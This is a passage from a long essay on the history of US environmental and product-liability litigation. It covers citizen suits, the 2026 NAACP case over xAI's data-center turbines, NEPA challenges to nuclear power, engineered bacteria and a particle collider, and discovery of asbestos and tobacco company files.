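Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation (1987) did more damage. Gwaltney ran a meatpacking plant on the Pagan River in Virginia and reported repeatedly exceeding its limits for chlorine, nitrogen and fecal bacteria between 1981 and 1984. Two environmental groups sued in June 1984. By then Gwaltney had installed better equipment, and its last reported violation was in May. The trial judge imposed a penalty of $1,285,322. But the Clean Water Act lets citizens sue someone who is alleged "to be in violation", and Justice Thurgood Marshall read the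 present tense literally. He held that citizens could not sue over violations entirely in the past, but could sue if they alleged in good faith that the violations were continuing or likely to recur. When the case went back to the lower courts, only the nitrogen violations met that standard, and the penalty fell to $289,822.

After Gwaltney, a company that gets a notice letter can often avoid a suit by fixing the problem within 60 days. This is good for the river, but the group that found the violation goes unpaid for its work, because without a judgment there is no fee award. It also gives companies little reason to comply before somebody notices a violation. In 1990 Congress changed the Clean Air Act to allow suits over past violations if there is evidence that they were repeated, but it did not change the wording of the Clean Water Act.

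The Court became stricter about standing in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), which concerned the Endangered Species Act. The government had decided that federal agencies did not need to consult wildlife officials about projects they funded abroad. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife said they had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and hoped to go back, but they had no definite plans. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "some day" intentions were not enough. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a favorable ruling would probably relieve it.

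Scalia added that Congress could not get around this by giving everybody a right to sue. If any citizen could demand that officials obey the law, he argued, courts would take over the President's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. A citizen-suit provision could therefore authorize suits only by people with injuries of their own. This made little difference to suits against a local factory, because its neighbors could show such injuries. It mattered much more where the harm was remote or had not happened yet, which is why standing based on the risk of a future disaster remains difficult to establish.

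It was still unclear whether a penalty paid to the Treasury would help the plaintiff. In 1998, in a case about late paperwork on hazardous chemicals, the Supreme Court held that it did not when the violations had ended before the suit. Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw (2000) held that a penalty could help when the violations were still going on at the time the plaintiffs filed.

Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, and discharged its wastewater into the North Tyger River. It exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When Friends of the Earth and another group sent notice in 1992 that they intended to sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it instead. Laidlaw's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge decided that this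 was not diligent prosecution, so the groups could proceed with their suit.

In 1997 the judge imposed a penalty of $405,800, or about $830 for each mercury violation. This was less than half of the $1,092,581 he found Laidlaw had saved by delaying compliance, but he expected that paying the plaintiffs' legal fees would add to the deterrent. He refused an injunction because Laidlaw had largely complied since August 1992, and he found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river.

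An appeals court threw the case out, reasoning that a penalty paid to the government could not help the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court reversed, seven to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the plaintiffs had to show an injury to themselves, not to the environment, and that people who had stopped fishing and swimming in the river out of reasonable concern about the pollution had shown one. Penalties helped them, she wrote, by discouraging Laidlaw from polluting again. Laidlaw had by then closed the plant, but the Court said the closure would end the case only if it was absolutely clear that the violations could not recur.

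Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but thought it was a difficult question whether Congress could let private parties collect public fines, because the Constitution gives executive power to the President. He said the Court should leave the question for a case in which the parties had argued it. Defendants and then the Justice Department raised that constitutional objection in the suit over xAI's turbines.

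### Who sues, and whether it helps

Few studies have measured what citizen suits achieve. In "Private Enforcement of Federal Environmental Law" (1992), the economists Wendy Naysnerski and Tom Tietenberg compared how often private plaintiffs used different federal statutes. The suits were concentrated under the Clean Water Act, which they attributed to costs and rewards: violations cost little to prove, courts could impose penalties, and winning plaintiffs recovered their legal fees. The history of the Clean Air Act fits this explanation well. Its citizen-suit provision was older, but until 1990 courts could not impose penalties in citizen suits under it, and most air polluters filed nothing as convenient for proving violations as the monthly discharge reports under the Clean Water Act. Counting lawsuits does not, however, show whether they made rivers cleaner.

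Private suits might also accomplish less than they seem to. If a regulator cuts back because an environmental group is suing polluters, the public gets the same enforcement from different people. Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack tested this in "Private Citizen Suits and Public Enforcement: Substitutes or Complements?" (2010), using enforcement records under the Clean Water Act. The effect is hard to test because a plant with a bad record attracts both inspectors and plaintiffs, so a simple comparison would make it look as if suits caused inspections. They found that public inspections and sanctions responded differently to private suits, which partly replaced public enforcement and partly added to it. This is evidence that private suits do more than replace public enforcement, but also that the number of private suits overstates the extra enforcement.

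Citizen suits are hard to count because many disputes end with a notice letter or a quiet settlement, and a count of published court opinions misses both. David Adelman and Jori Reilly-Diakun made one of the more thorough recent attempts in "Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top" (2021), which covers suits from the 2010s. They found that filings were concentrated in a few states, mostly those where environmental politics was already strong. Congress meant citizen suits to make up for weak regulators, but the groups that bring them need donors, members and local lawyers, who are scarcer where regulators are weak.

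"The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law" (1990), by the legal scholar Michael Greve, argued that citizen suits mainly served to finance the environmental movement. In Greve's account, plaintiffs picked companies whose reports made the case easy, whether or not the pollution did much harm, and then collected fees, while a regulator would have spent the same effort on the worst hazards. Plaintiffs often settled for a payment to an environmental project instead of a penalty to the Treasury, and the project might belong to one of their allies.

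Some of this is true. The Laidlaw judge found no harm to the river, and a small scrapyard that receives a notice letter about its stormwater may settle because the plaintiffs' legal fees could exceed any penalty. Citizen suits also concentrate on pollution that has to be reported. They do little about fertilizer and manure running off farm fields, a leading cause of river pollution, since most of that runoff needs no permit and nobody has to report it.

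Supporters reply that regulators could have brought these easy cases and did not. They argue that a company that has certified its own violations month after month has little reason to object to being sued just because worse polluters exist. Plaintiffs recover fees only if they win or settle, judges can cut inflated bills, and the Justice Department gets 45 days to review a proposed settlement before the court approves it.

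Some defendants are harder to beat. In 2010 Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil, one of the richest companies in the world, under the Clean Air Act over its refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, Texas. They relied largely on the company's own emissions reports. A judge imposed a penalty of $14.25 million, which the full federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi left in place in December 2024. The suit took 14 years, and the groups could hardly have started it without the prospect of recovering their legal fees.

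The critics are right that private plaintiffs set poor priorities for a whole country. But an advocate concerned with one violation does not need a suit to be the best use of public money, and without the suit the law would often not be enforced at all.

### The turbines at xAI's data center

The AI company xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, is the defendant in a closely watched citizen suit. It trains and runs its chatbot Grok at data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. It needed power for its Colossus 2 center faster than the grid could supply it, so it put gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit.

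Together, the NAACP says, those turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. A new source of that kind needs a federal permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, and the permit would require the best available pollution controls. The plaintiffs have to show that the turbines needed a permit and did not have one, but they do not have to show that anyone has developed asthma.

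The case closely follows the usual steps. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14. To establish standing, it describes members such as a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines, worries about her lungs and wears earplugs at night. Others spend less time outdoors or have relatives over less often. Their accounts resemble those of the people who stopped swimming in the North Tyger River. Two nonprofit law firms, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, represent the NAACP, so it did not have to raise money for a large legal team.

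xAI argues that the turbines are exempt because they sit on trailers and are therefore mobile. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company so in July 2025. The plaintiffs reply that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. In January 2026 the EPA had also stated, in a new rule on turbine emissions, that a turbine on a trailer can still be stationary, although Greenberg Traurig points out that the parties may disagree about whether that rule bears on this kind of permit.

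In June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and end it. *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (Daly and Condon, 2026) quotes the department's position that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's responsibility, not that of "private interest groups". The department also submitted a Pentagon declaration about the military's use of Grok. xAI later told an appeals court that the military relied on Grok "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict" (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026).

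The Clean Air Act lets the government displace a citizen suit by suing the polluter and prosecuting the case diligently. The government's request was unusual because it sought to stop the citizen suit without doing that. Greenberg Traurig notes that the request is also weak because officials normally have discretion over whether to punish a violation, but here neither the EPA nor the state had required xAI to get the permit at all. If a decision not to require a permit could end a citizen suit, the suits would be unavailable in the situation Congress largely designed them for.

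Judge Debra Brown rejected the request on October 19. She ruled that the government could join the case but that "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Clean Air Act let it dismiss the suit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Four days later, the government filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

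On October 30 Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports her holding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, and that the state regulator's contrary view did not bind the court. She also answered the constitutional question Kennedy had raised in Laidlaw, writing that citizens who sue in their own names over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power". Her answer does not bind other courts, and a higher court may disagree. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, another law firm's analysis, warns that a government victory could limit citizen suits under other statutes too.

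The NAACP has won every major ruling so far, but the turbines have kept running. Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction in May, and the court postponed the hearing it had set for August 24. xAI had 18 turbines in Southaven in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The company has agreed with the state to remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027, according to a report on the trading platform Webull, and is replacing them with a permanent 41-turbine plant that it got a permit for in March. xAI may have had almost two years of power from the temporary turbines before any court reaches a final judgment.

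Removing them would not necessarily end the case, because the Clean Air Act allows penalties for repeated past violations. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the judge treated the missing permit as a single continuing violation, a full year would cost at most

365 × $124,426 ≈ $45.4 million.

She could count more than one violation per day, but she could also impose much less than the maximum, especially since the state had told xAI it was exempt. Daly and Condon put the cost of the data center at $20 billion. A company racing to train larger models might well pay $45 million for a year's head start, so the injunction is worth far more to the plaintiffs than the penalty.

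Even a complete victory would not change how Grok behaves. The Clean Air Act regulates the turbines' emissions, and xAI could comply by getting a permit and installing better controls, or by buying its electricity elsewhere. A court applying the Act has no reason to consider whether the model deceives its users or helps them build weapons. Congress has set no comparable limit on such behavior that a neighbor could enforce, and whether newer AI statutes allow private suits is a separate question. Advocates can use environmental law to make a data center slower or more expensive to build, but this burdens careful and reckless developers equally if they use the same turbines.

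## 1971–2010: suits over nuclear power, altered organisms and a particle collider

The NAACP could sue xAI because the turbines were already running. Other small groups have sued over technologies that had not yet hurt anyone and might never do so. They mostly sued the government rather than a company, usually under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on January 1, 1970.

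### What NEPA requires

NEPA requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the likely effects and the alternatives, before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Granting a license counts as an action, and funding a project can too. An agency that is unsure whether the effects will be significant can first write a shorter environmental assessment. If it finds that they won't be, it doesn't have to write the full statement.

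Under NEPA, an agency may conclude that a project will ruin a river and approve it anyway. The Supreme Court wrote in Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989) that the law prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". A plaintiff who wins therefore gets disclosure and a delay while the agency does the study, but not a ban.

NEPA has no citizen-suit provision, so plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. Plaintiffs need standing and must show that the agency failed to examine the technology properly, but they don't have to prove that the technology is dangerous. The judge normally decides from the agency's file, with no jury and little or no discovery. These cases are therefore far cheaper than a product-liability trial, but plaintiffs rarely see a company's internal documents.

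### Warm water at Calvert Cliffs

The first important NEPA case concerned nuclear power, though not the risk of meltdowns. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, objected that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was ignoring effects such as the heated water that nuclear plants discharge. The AEC, which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, studied radiation hazards but considered most other effects outside its responsibility. It did not require its staff to consider them until March 1971, 14 months after NEPA took effect. Even then, its licensing boards could ignore them unless somebody raised them at a hearing.

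The plaintiffs asked the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, to reject these rules, and it did so in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The judges held that NEPA gives agencies discretion over the result but very little over the procedure. The AEC had to investigate environmental effects itself and weigh them against the benefits of each plant.

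The decision affected pending applications for 97 reactors, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, published the same year. The AEC stopped licensing plants for 18 months while it rewrote its rules, according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*. But in November 1971 the AEC let construction at Calvert Cliffs continue during the new review, partly because stopping would have been expensive. The review found no major harm to the environment, and the plant began producing power in 1975.

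### The cap on nuclear liability

Some neighbors of two nuclear plants Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina feared a major accident. They challenged one plant's permit under NEPA and lost, because the D.C. Circuit found the impact statement adequate. They then challenged the statute that had made private nuclear power possible.

An AEC report in 1957 had estimated that the worst accident at a fairly small reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million per plant, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) recounts, and companies would not build without protection from the rest. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped the total liability for one accident at $560 million. After the worst accident in the AEC report, the fund would have covered

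$560 million / $7,000 million = 8%

of the property damage, with nothing left for the dead and injured. In return, from 1966, plant operators had to give up their main legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. By 1978 the money would have come from three places: $315 million from the operators of all 63 licensed plants, $140 million from insurers and $105 million from the government.

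Shavell saw a problem with harms too large for the injurer to pay for. The liability cap worsened that problem by design, because even a utility with billions in assets would owe only its share of the fund.

Standing was difficult to establish because a catastrophic accident was so unlikely. *Accidents and Bookies*, a commentary on the trial judge's 1977 ruling, cites a federal estimate of about one such accident in a million years of a reactor's operation. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether so small a risk was enough for standing. It relied instead on more immediate injuries, since the plants would warm two nearby lakes and release a little radiation. To connect these injuries to the liability cap, the Court cited industry executives who had told Congress that they would not build reactors without it. If the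 cap were struck down, the plants would probably close and the lakes would not be warmed. Justice Potter Stewart objected that an interest in the local water temperature should not let anyone challenge a law about accidents that had not happened.

The neighbors won in the trial court, but the Supreme Court upheld the cap. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, that an accident large enough to exceed it was extremely unlikely, and that Congress had promised to act further if one occurred. Victims also got a guaranteed fund instead of an uncertain claim against a utility that might go bankrupt.

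The trial judge had thought the cap would encourage carelessness. Burger replied that federal licensing was strict and that a utility would lose heavily in any accident. His reply is only partly convincing, because although the loss of a reactor is a strong reason to be careful, the utility's loss is the same whether the accident harms no neighbors or kills thousands of them. Congress has renewed the cap several times since, and the fund has grown to roughly $16 billion.

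### Fear after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, an accident badly damaged one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The other was already shut down for refueling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing from the AEC, ordered it to stay shut. Some residents formed People Against Nuclear Energy to keep it shut. The NRC had already studied the effects of another accident, so the group argued that a restart would harm people even without one, because they would live in constant fear. It asked the courts to make the NRC study that psychological damage.

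The D.C. Circuit agreed, though one of the three judges objected that the group had obtained "a court-imposed paralysis of nuclear power". The Supreme Court reversed unanimously in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that NEPA covers effects on the physical environment, and that a risk "is, by definition, unrealized in the physical world".

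Rehnquist added that the effects of an accident itself were "an entirely different case", so an agency may have to study what a meltdown would do, even though it need not study the effects of people's fear of one. His opinion was more damaging to safety advocates where it said that people who simply think a technology is not worth the risk should take their argument to the political process.

It remained unclear how unlikely an accident could be and still require study by an agency. Federal regulations at the time required a "worst case" analysis when important information was missing. Critics said this condemned agencies to an endless series of "what ifs", according to Environmental Law Reporter (1985). One appeals court had required officials to consider that even the slightest exposure to a herbicide might cause cancer. In 1986, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality replaced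 the rule with one that still covered unlikely catastrophes, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The Council has since rescinded all its NEPA regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025).

### Bacteria on a potato field

Some bacteria that live on leaves help frost form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, engineered a version that does not, and planned to spray it on crops in northern California. The test would have been the first approved release of genetically engineered organisms in the United States. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a small group led by the writer Jeremy Rifkin, feared that the bacteria would spread and disrupt the environment. In 1983, it and two other groups sued to halt this test and every other release until the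 National Institutes of Health (NIH) had done the studies that NEPA required.

NIH's scientific advisers had first backed the test by seven votes to five, then by 19 to 0 after the researchers reduced it from six sites to one. But the minutes contained just one sentence on the possibility that the bacteria would spread, taken almost word for word from the researchers' proposal. According to that sentence, some bacteria might travel by air or on insects, but the numbers would be small. NIH itself had named the spread of altered organisms as a potential hazard in 1976.

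A judge stopped the test in May 1984, about a week before it was due to begin. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept the test on hold until NIH wrote a proper environmental assessment, but lifted the judge's ban on NIH approving other releases. The university argued that NEPA did not bind it because it was not a federal agency. The court replied that NIH approval was a condition of the university's research funding, so the test could not go ahead without a valid approval. The order did not cover private companies that submitted their experiments to NIH voluntarily.

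Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but criticized the plaintiffs, who had sent no comments on the test when NIH invited them. He thought the scientists were probably right about the risk, and warned that it would be a "national catastrophe" if delaying tactics crippled genetic engineering.

Lindow sprayed his potatoes in April 1987, about three years late, with no known harm. By then Rifkin's group had lost a suit over a company's similar test, because a judge found that the EPA's permit complied with the federal pesticide statute. The group lost another case in 1987, in which it had sought a study of the government's whole research program on faster-growing farm animals. The D.C. Circuit held that choosing a research focus was not a proposal that required an impact statement.

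Alfalfa farmers had more success at first. In 2007 a court stopped most new planting of an engineered variety because the Department of Agriculture had approved it without an environmental impact statement. The Supreme Court held in Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms (2010) that judges should not issue such injunctions automatically when an agency violates NEPA. The department completed the statement later that year and approved the crop again in 2011.

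### The end of the world in Hawaii

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border that was about to smash subatomic particles together at record energies. They alleged that the collisions might produce a small black hole that would swallow the Earth, or set off one of two other runaway reactions that would destroy it. In response, the US government cited a safety review from CERN, the European organization that runs the collider. The review found no basis for concern.

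In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor concluded that the collider was not a "major Federal action" and dismissed the case. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's governing council. Gillmor did not decide who was right about the physics, and she quoted Rehnquist's remark that policy disagreements belong in the political process.

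In an unpublished 2010 decision, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, added that speculative fear does not give a plaintiff standing. Even if it did, an American impact statement would not have stopped the European collider. The collider had started up before Gillmor ruled and had broken down after nine days for reasons unrelated to the suit, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009).

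The law professor Eric Johnson argued in "The Black Hole Case" (2009) that judges should not give up on such cases just because they cannot follow the science. They could instead ask whether the people who had declared the experiment safe had a stake in it, or had changed their reasoning when earlier arguments failed. That would be a sensible test for many disputes about new technology, but neither court in the Sancho case got far enough to try a similar one.

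### Why some suits worked, and what the delay was worth

The court stopped the bacteria test even though NIH's advisers had unanimously supported it, while Sancho and Wagner lost even though they alleged that the collider could end all human life. Neither court tried to estimate the likelihood of harm, so it explains little of this difference. Rifkin's group could show that NIH had approved the test and had plainly failed to do a required study. Sancho and Wagner could not show that there was a federal decision to study. A group that sues under NEPA should therefore look for gaps in the agency's paperwork before it looks for evidence of danger.

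For the same reason, a victory tends to be temporary. The government can fix the violation by writing a better document, as the Energy Department did for a laboratory for dangerous germs at Lawrence Livermore in California. A court had sent back the first assessment because it left out terrorism. The department added an analysis of terrorist attacks, and the Ninth Circuit approved the revised assessment in *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012).

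Critics say that these suits raised costs without making anything safer. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* draws on records from the AEC and engineering firms to estimate that Calvert Cliffs added two years to the time it took to build a nuclear plant. Suppose that a utility has spent $300 million on a plant and pays 8% interest. Two extra years then cost it

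$300 million × (1.08² − 1) ≈ $50 million.

None of that money made a meltdown less likely, because the new reviews mostly covered matters other than radiation. Some utilities presumably burned more coal in the meantime, and coal smoke kills people every year even when plants run normally.

The criticism is fair about safety, but it leaves out some of what the plaintiffs wanted. The Calvert Cliffs suit challenged the AEC's neglect of ordinary environmental damage and forced the agency to consider that damage at every plant. The AEC also caused part of the delay by ignoring the statute for more than a year. Nuclear construction costs rose for many other reasons, including high interest rates and the safety rules that followed Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the increase the lawsuits caused.

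The other suits achieved less. Duke was still building its plants when the Supreme Court ruled. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985, but mainly because the NRC itself had ordered it shut and it needed repairs. The three-year wait for the bacteria test was more useful, because the government used the time to decide which agencies would regulate engineered organisms. Nobody can show that any of these suits prevented a disaster, although that would be hard to show even if one had.

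### Seven County and the missing federal decision

The Supreme Court made such suits harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Environmental groups and a Colorado county had challenged a federal agency's approval of an 88-mile railroad in Utah, meant mainly to carry crude oil. They argued that the agency should have looked harder at the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. All eight participating justices ruled against them, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a five-justice majority that courts must give agencies substantial deference, and that an agency need not study separate projects that its decision might lead to.

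As Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* (2025) notes, the Court also said that a faulty study does not always require a judge to cancel the approval. That could deny plaintiffs the delay they mainly sued for. A judge today might still find NIH's single sentence about spreading bacteria inadequate, but could let the approval stand while NIH wrote a better one.

NEPA is harder still to use against AI development. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) explains that the law applies to projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves, and a company normally needs no federal permission to train a model. A data center on federal land might require an impact statement, but the statement would mostly cover land, water and power. After Seven County, a judge would probably treat the model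 as a separate project, even if plaintiffs argued that a disaster it caused was also an effect of approving the building. Under Metropolitan Edison, the neighbors' fear of the model would not count either. The groups that went to court in November 2026 to halt frontier AI development sued the companies instead.

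## 1973–2023: internal documents in the asbestos, tobacco and PFAS cases

People who sue a company often learn through pre-trial discovery what it knows about its own product, which people who sue an agency over a flawed study seldom do. From the 1970s on, plaintiffs used discovery to obtain the files of asbestos, cigarette and chemical companies, and legislators, regulators and the public eventually saw some of what they found. The process was slow, and several of the people whose cases exposed the files died before it ended.

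### What each side can demand

A plaintiff's lawyers usually begin with written questions and a list of the documents they want, such as all research on whether a product causes cancer. The company can object that a request is vague or too broad, and if the two sides cannot agree, a judge decides. The lawyers then take depositions, in which they can question the person who wrote a memo about what it says. A company that defies an order to produce documents risks a fine. The judge may also tell jurors they can assume the missing documents would have hurt the company's case.

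Companies can withhold some internal documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice and the lawyer's answers, and the work-product rule protects much of what lawyers prepare for litigation. A company that withholds documents on these grounds normally has to list them in a privilege log, with the author, date and subject of each. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a rat toxicity study by sending it to a lawyer. Under the crime-fraud exception, a client also loses the privilege by using a lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud.

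A smoker with lung cancer has some medical records, while a cigarette company has millions of pages to search. This difference sometimes favors the smoker, but the company can afford the search. It can refuse every request until a judge orders it to comply, or hand over so much paper that nobody has time to read it. It can also question the plaintiff's doctors and relatives for days while the plaintiff's lawyer attends unpaid. Demands for documents can burden small organizations too, as advocacy groups found when OpenAI sent them some.

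Minnesota's suit against the tobacco industry gives an idea of the scale. In *Decades of Deceit* (1999), Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, who represented the state, quote the trial judge's estimate of how long five lawyers would need to read nine million pages. At a page a minute, 12 hours a day and five days a week, they would get through

5 × 12 × 60 × 5 × 52 = 936,000 pages a year

and finish in a little under ten years. The companies ended up producing about 35 million pages, which would have taken the same five lawyers 37 years.

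### Asbestos and the Sumner Simpson papers

Ward Stephenson, a lawyer in Orange, Texas, filed the first product suit over asbestos in 1966, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Present at the creation*. His client, insulation worker Claude Tomplait, lost at trial. Stephenson then sued on behalf of Clarence Borel, who had worked with asbestos insulation since 1936. Borel testified that he blew the dust out of his nostrils by the handful, and that he and the other insulators believed it dissolved in the lungs. Surgeons removed his right lung in February 1970 and found mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and he died before the trial.

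The jury found the manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn Borel, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), seven years after Tomplait's suit. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the decision, they should have tested their products and kept up with research that had been public for over 30 years.

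Stephenson won without any secret files. Doctors had described asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in the 1920s, and the US Public Health Service had documented the risk in textile factories by 1938. But manufacturers could also point to a 1945 survey of insulators in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases and described the work as relatively safe, although about 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years and the disease usually takes ten to 25 years to appear. The companies could still tell jurors that they had only recently learned of the danger to insulators, and jurors often believed them.

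Ronald Motley, a South Carolina lawyer, was losing cases to that defense when he looked through a courthouse archive in Newark, New Jersey, in 1978. According to a Reuters investigation that Claims Journal carried in 2019, he found a list of the evidence in another worker's suit and used it to obtain a carton of papers that had belonged to Sumner Simpson, a former president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. In 1935 Simpson had written to a lawyer at another asbestos company that "the less said about asbestos," the better off they were.

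The papers shifted the cases from what companies should have known to what they had concealed. A judge in South Carolina granted a new trial to the family of an insulation worker who had died, and the case then settled. Motley also gave copies to other lawyers, a reporter and a member of Congress, who used them in hearings within months. The industry had been lobbying for a bill to make taxpayers pay some of the workers' claims, but the bill did not pass.

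Regulators made less use of the papers. Reuters credits them with new workplace safety rules, but the federal government had already set its first limits on asbestos dust in the early 1970s. The EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, lost in court two years later, and did not ban the last type still in use in the United States until 2024. By then, lawsuits had largely driven the manufacturers out of the business. Scores of companies went bankrupt and set up trusts for victims, which have paid more than $30 billion. Lawyers working for contingency fees financed the early cases and took a share of the later payouts.

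### How the courts closed their files

Motley could read the list in Newark because the federal rules of 1938 required the parties to file much of their discovery with the court. A judge could make an exception by issuing a protective order, which forbids the parties from sharing what they have obtained, but these orders were not yet routine and none covered the Simpson papers.

Discovery material became easier to keep secret after Seattle Times v. Rhinehart (1984), in which the Supreme Court let a judge stop a newspaper from publishing a religious group's lists of members and donors. The newspaper had obtained the lists through discovery after the group sued it. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that pretrial depositions "are not public components of a civil trial", and lawyers for manufacturers were soon citing the case. Their trade association advised them in 1987 to ask for protective orders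 even when they had no special claim of confidentiality. Since 2000, federal rules have forbidden parties to file most discovery material unless they use it in the case.

Many judges also let companies seal the documents that reach the court file. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) covers 115 of the biggest groups of defective-product cases over 20 years and reports that judges sealed evidence about health and safety in about half of them. Judges are supposed to weigh the public interest before sealing evidence, but they gave no explanation in 85% of the cases where they sealed it, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Court Secrecy in Drug Product Liability Cases* (2019). Levine (2019), one of the reporters, told a congressional committee that nobody had measured the practice before. In 1991, Arthur Miller, a leading scholar of court procedure, could write that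 the critics of secrecy had only anecdotes.

The count shows that secrecy is common, but not how many injuries openness would have prevented. Companies also have some legitimate reasons for wanting secrecy. Their files contain trade secrets, the accusations against them may be false, and they hand over documents more readily if they know the documents will stay confidential. Another article in the series, carried by Claims Journal (2019), found that plaintiffs' lawyers often agree to secrecy. Their duty is to their clients, and a client with hospital bills may reasonably prefer a larger settlement to a public archive. Congress has considered bills to limit secrecy in such cases since the early 1990s but has never passed one.

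Sealed documents sometimes become public. A lawyer can read them aloud at trial, or a newspaper can ask the judge to unseal them. A settlement can require the company to publish them, a legislature can subpoena them, and an employee can leak them. Internal research at social media companies has reached the public by several of these routes, as tobacco company documents did earlier and on a larger scale.

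### Four decades of losses to the cigarette companies

A smoker first sued a cigarette company in 1954. Hundreds more suits followed over the next four decades, but no smoker or smoker's family won and kept a judgment, according to Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*. Most of the suits never reached a jury. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* estimates that of nearly 150 suits that ended in the 1950s and 1960s, only 10 or 15 produced a verdict or a ruling for the industry. The plaintiffs gave up in most of the others.

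The tobacco companies at first argued that nobody had proved that smoking causes cancer. That defense won a trial in Louisiana in 1960, although one defendant, R.J. Reynolds, had in its files a 1953 report by its own scientist Claude Teague, which concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link. Ciresi and his co-authors think such documents would surely have changed the verdict. Teague was reviewing other people's research, though, and the jurors might have dismissed his report. A 1958 report would have been harder to explain. In it, three British scientists, at least one of whom worked for British-American Tobacco, wrote that everyone they met on a visit to the American companies, except one man, believed that smoking causes lung cancer.

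After the government put warnings on cigarette packs in 1966, tobacco companies argued that everyone knew the risks and that smokers had chosen to take them. The obvious reply was that addiction limited smokers' ability to choose. Brown & Williamson's top lawyer had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it, but plaintiffs did not have that document.

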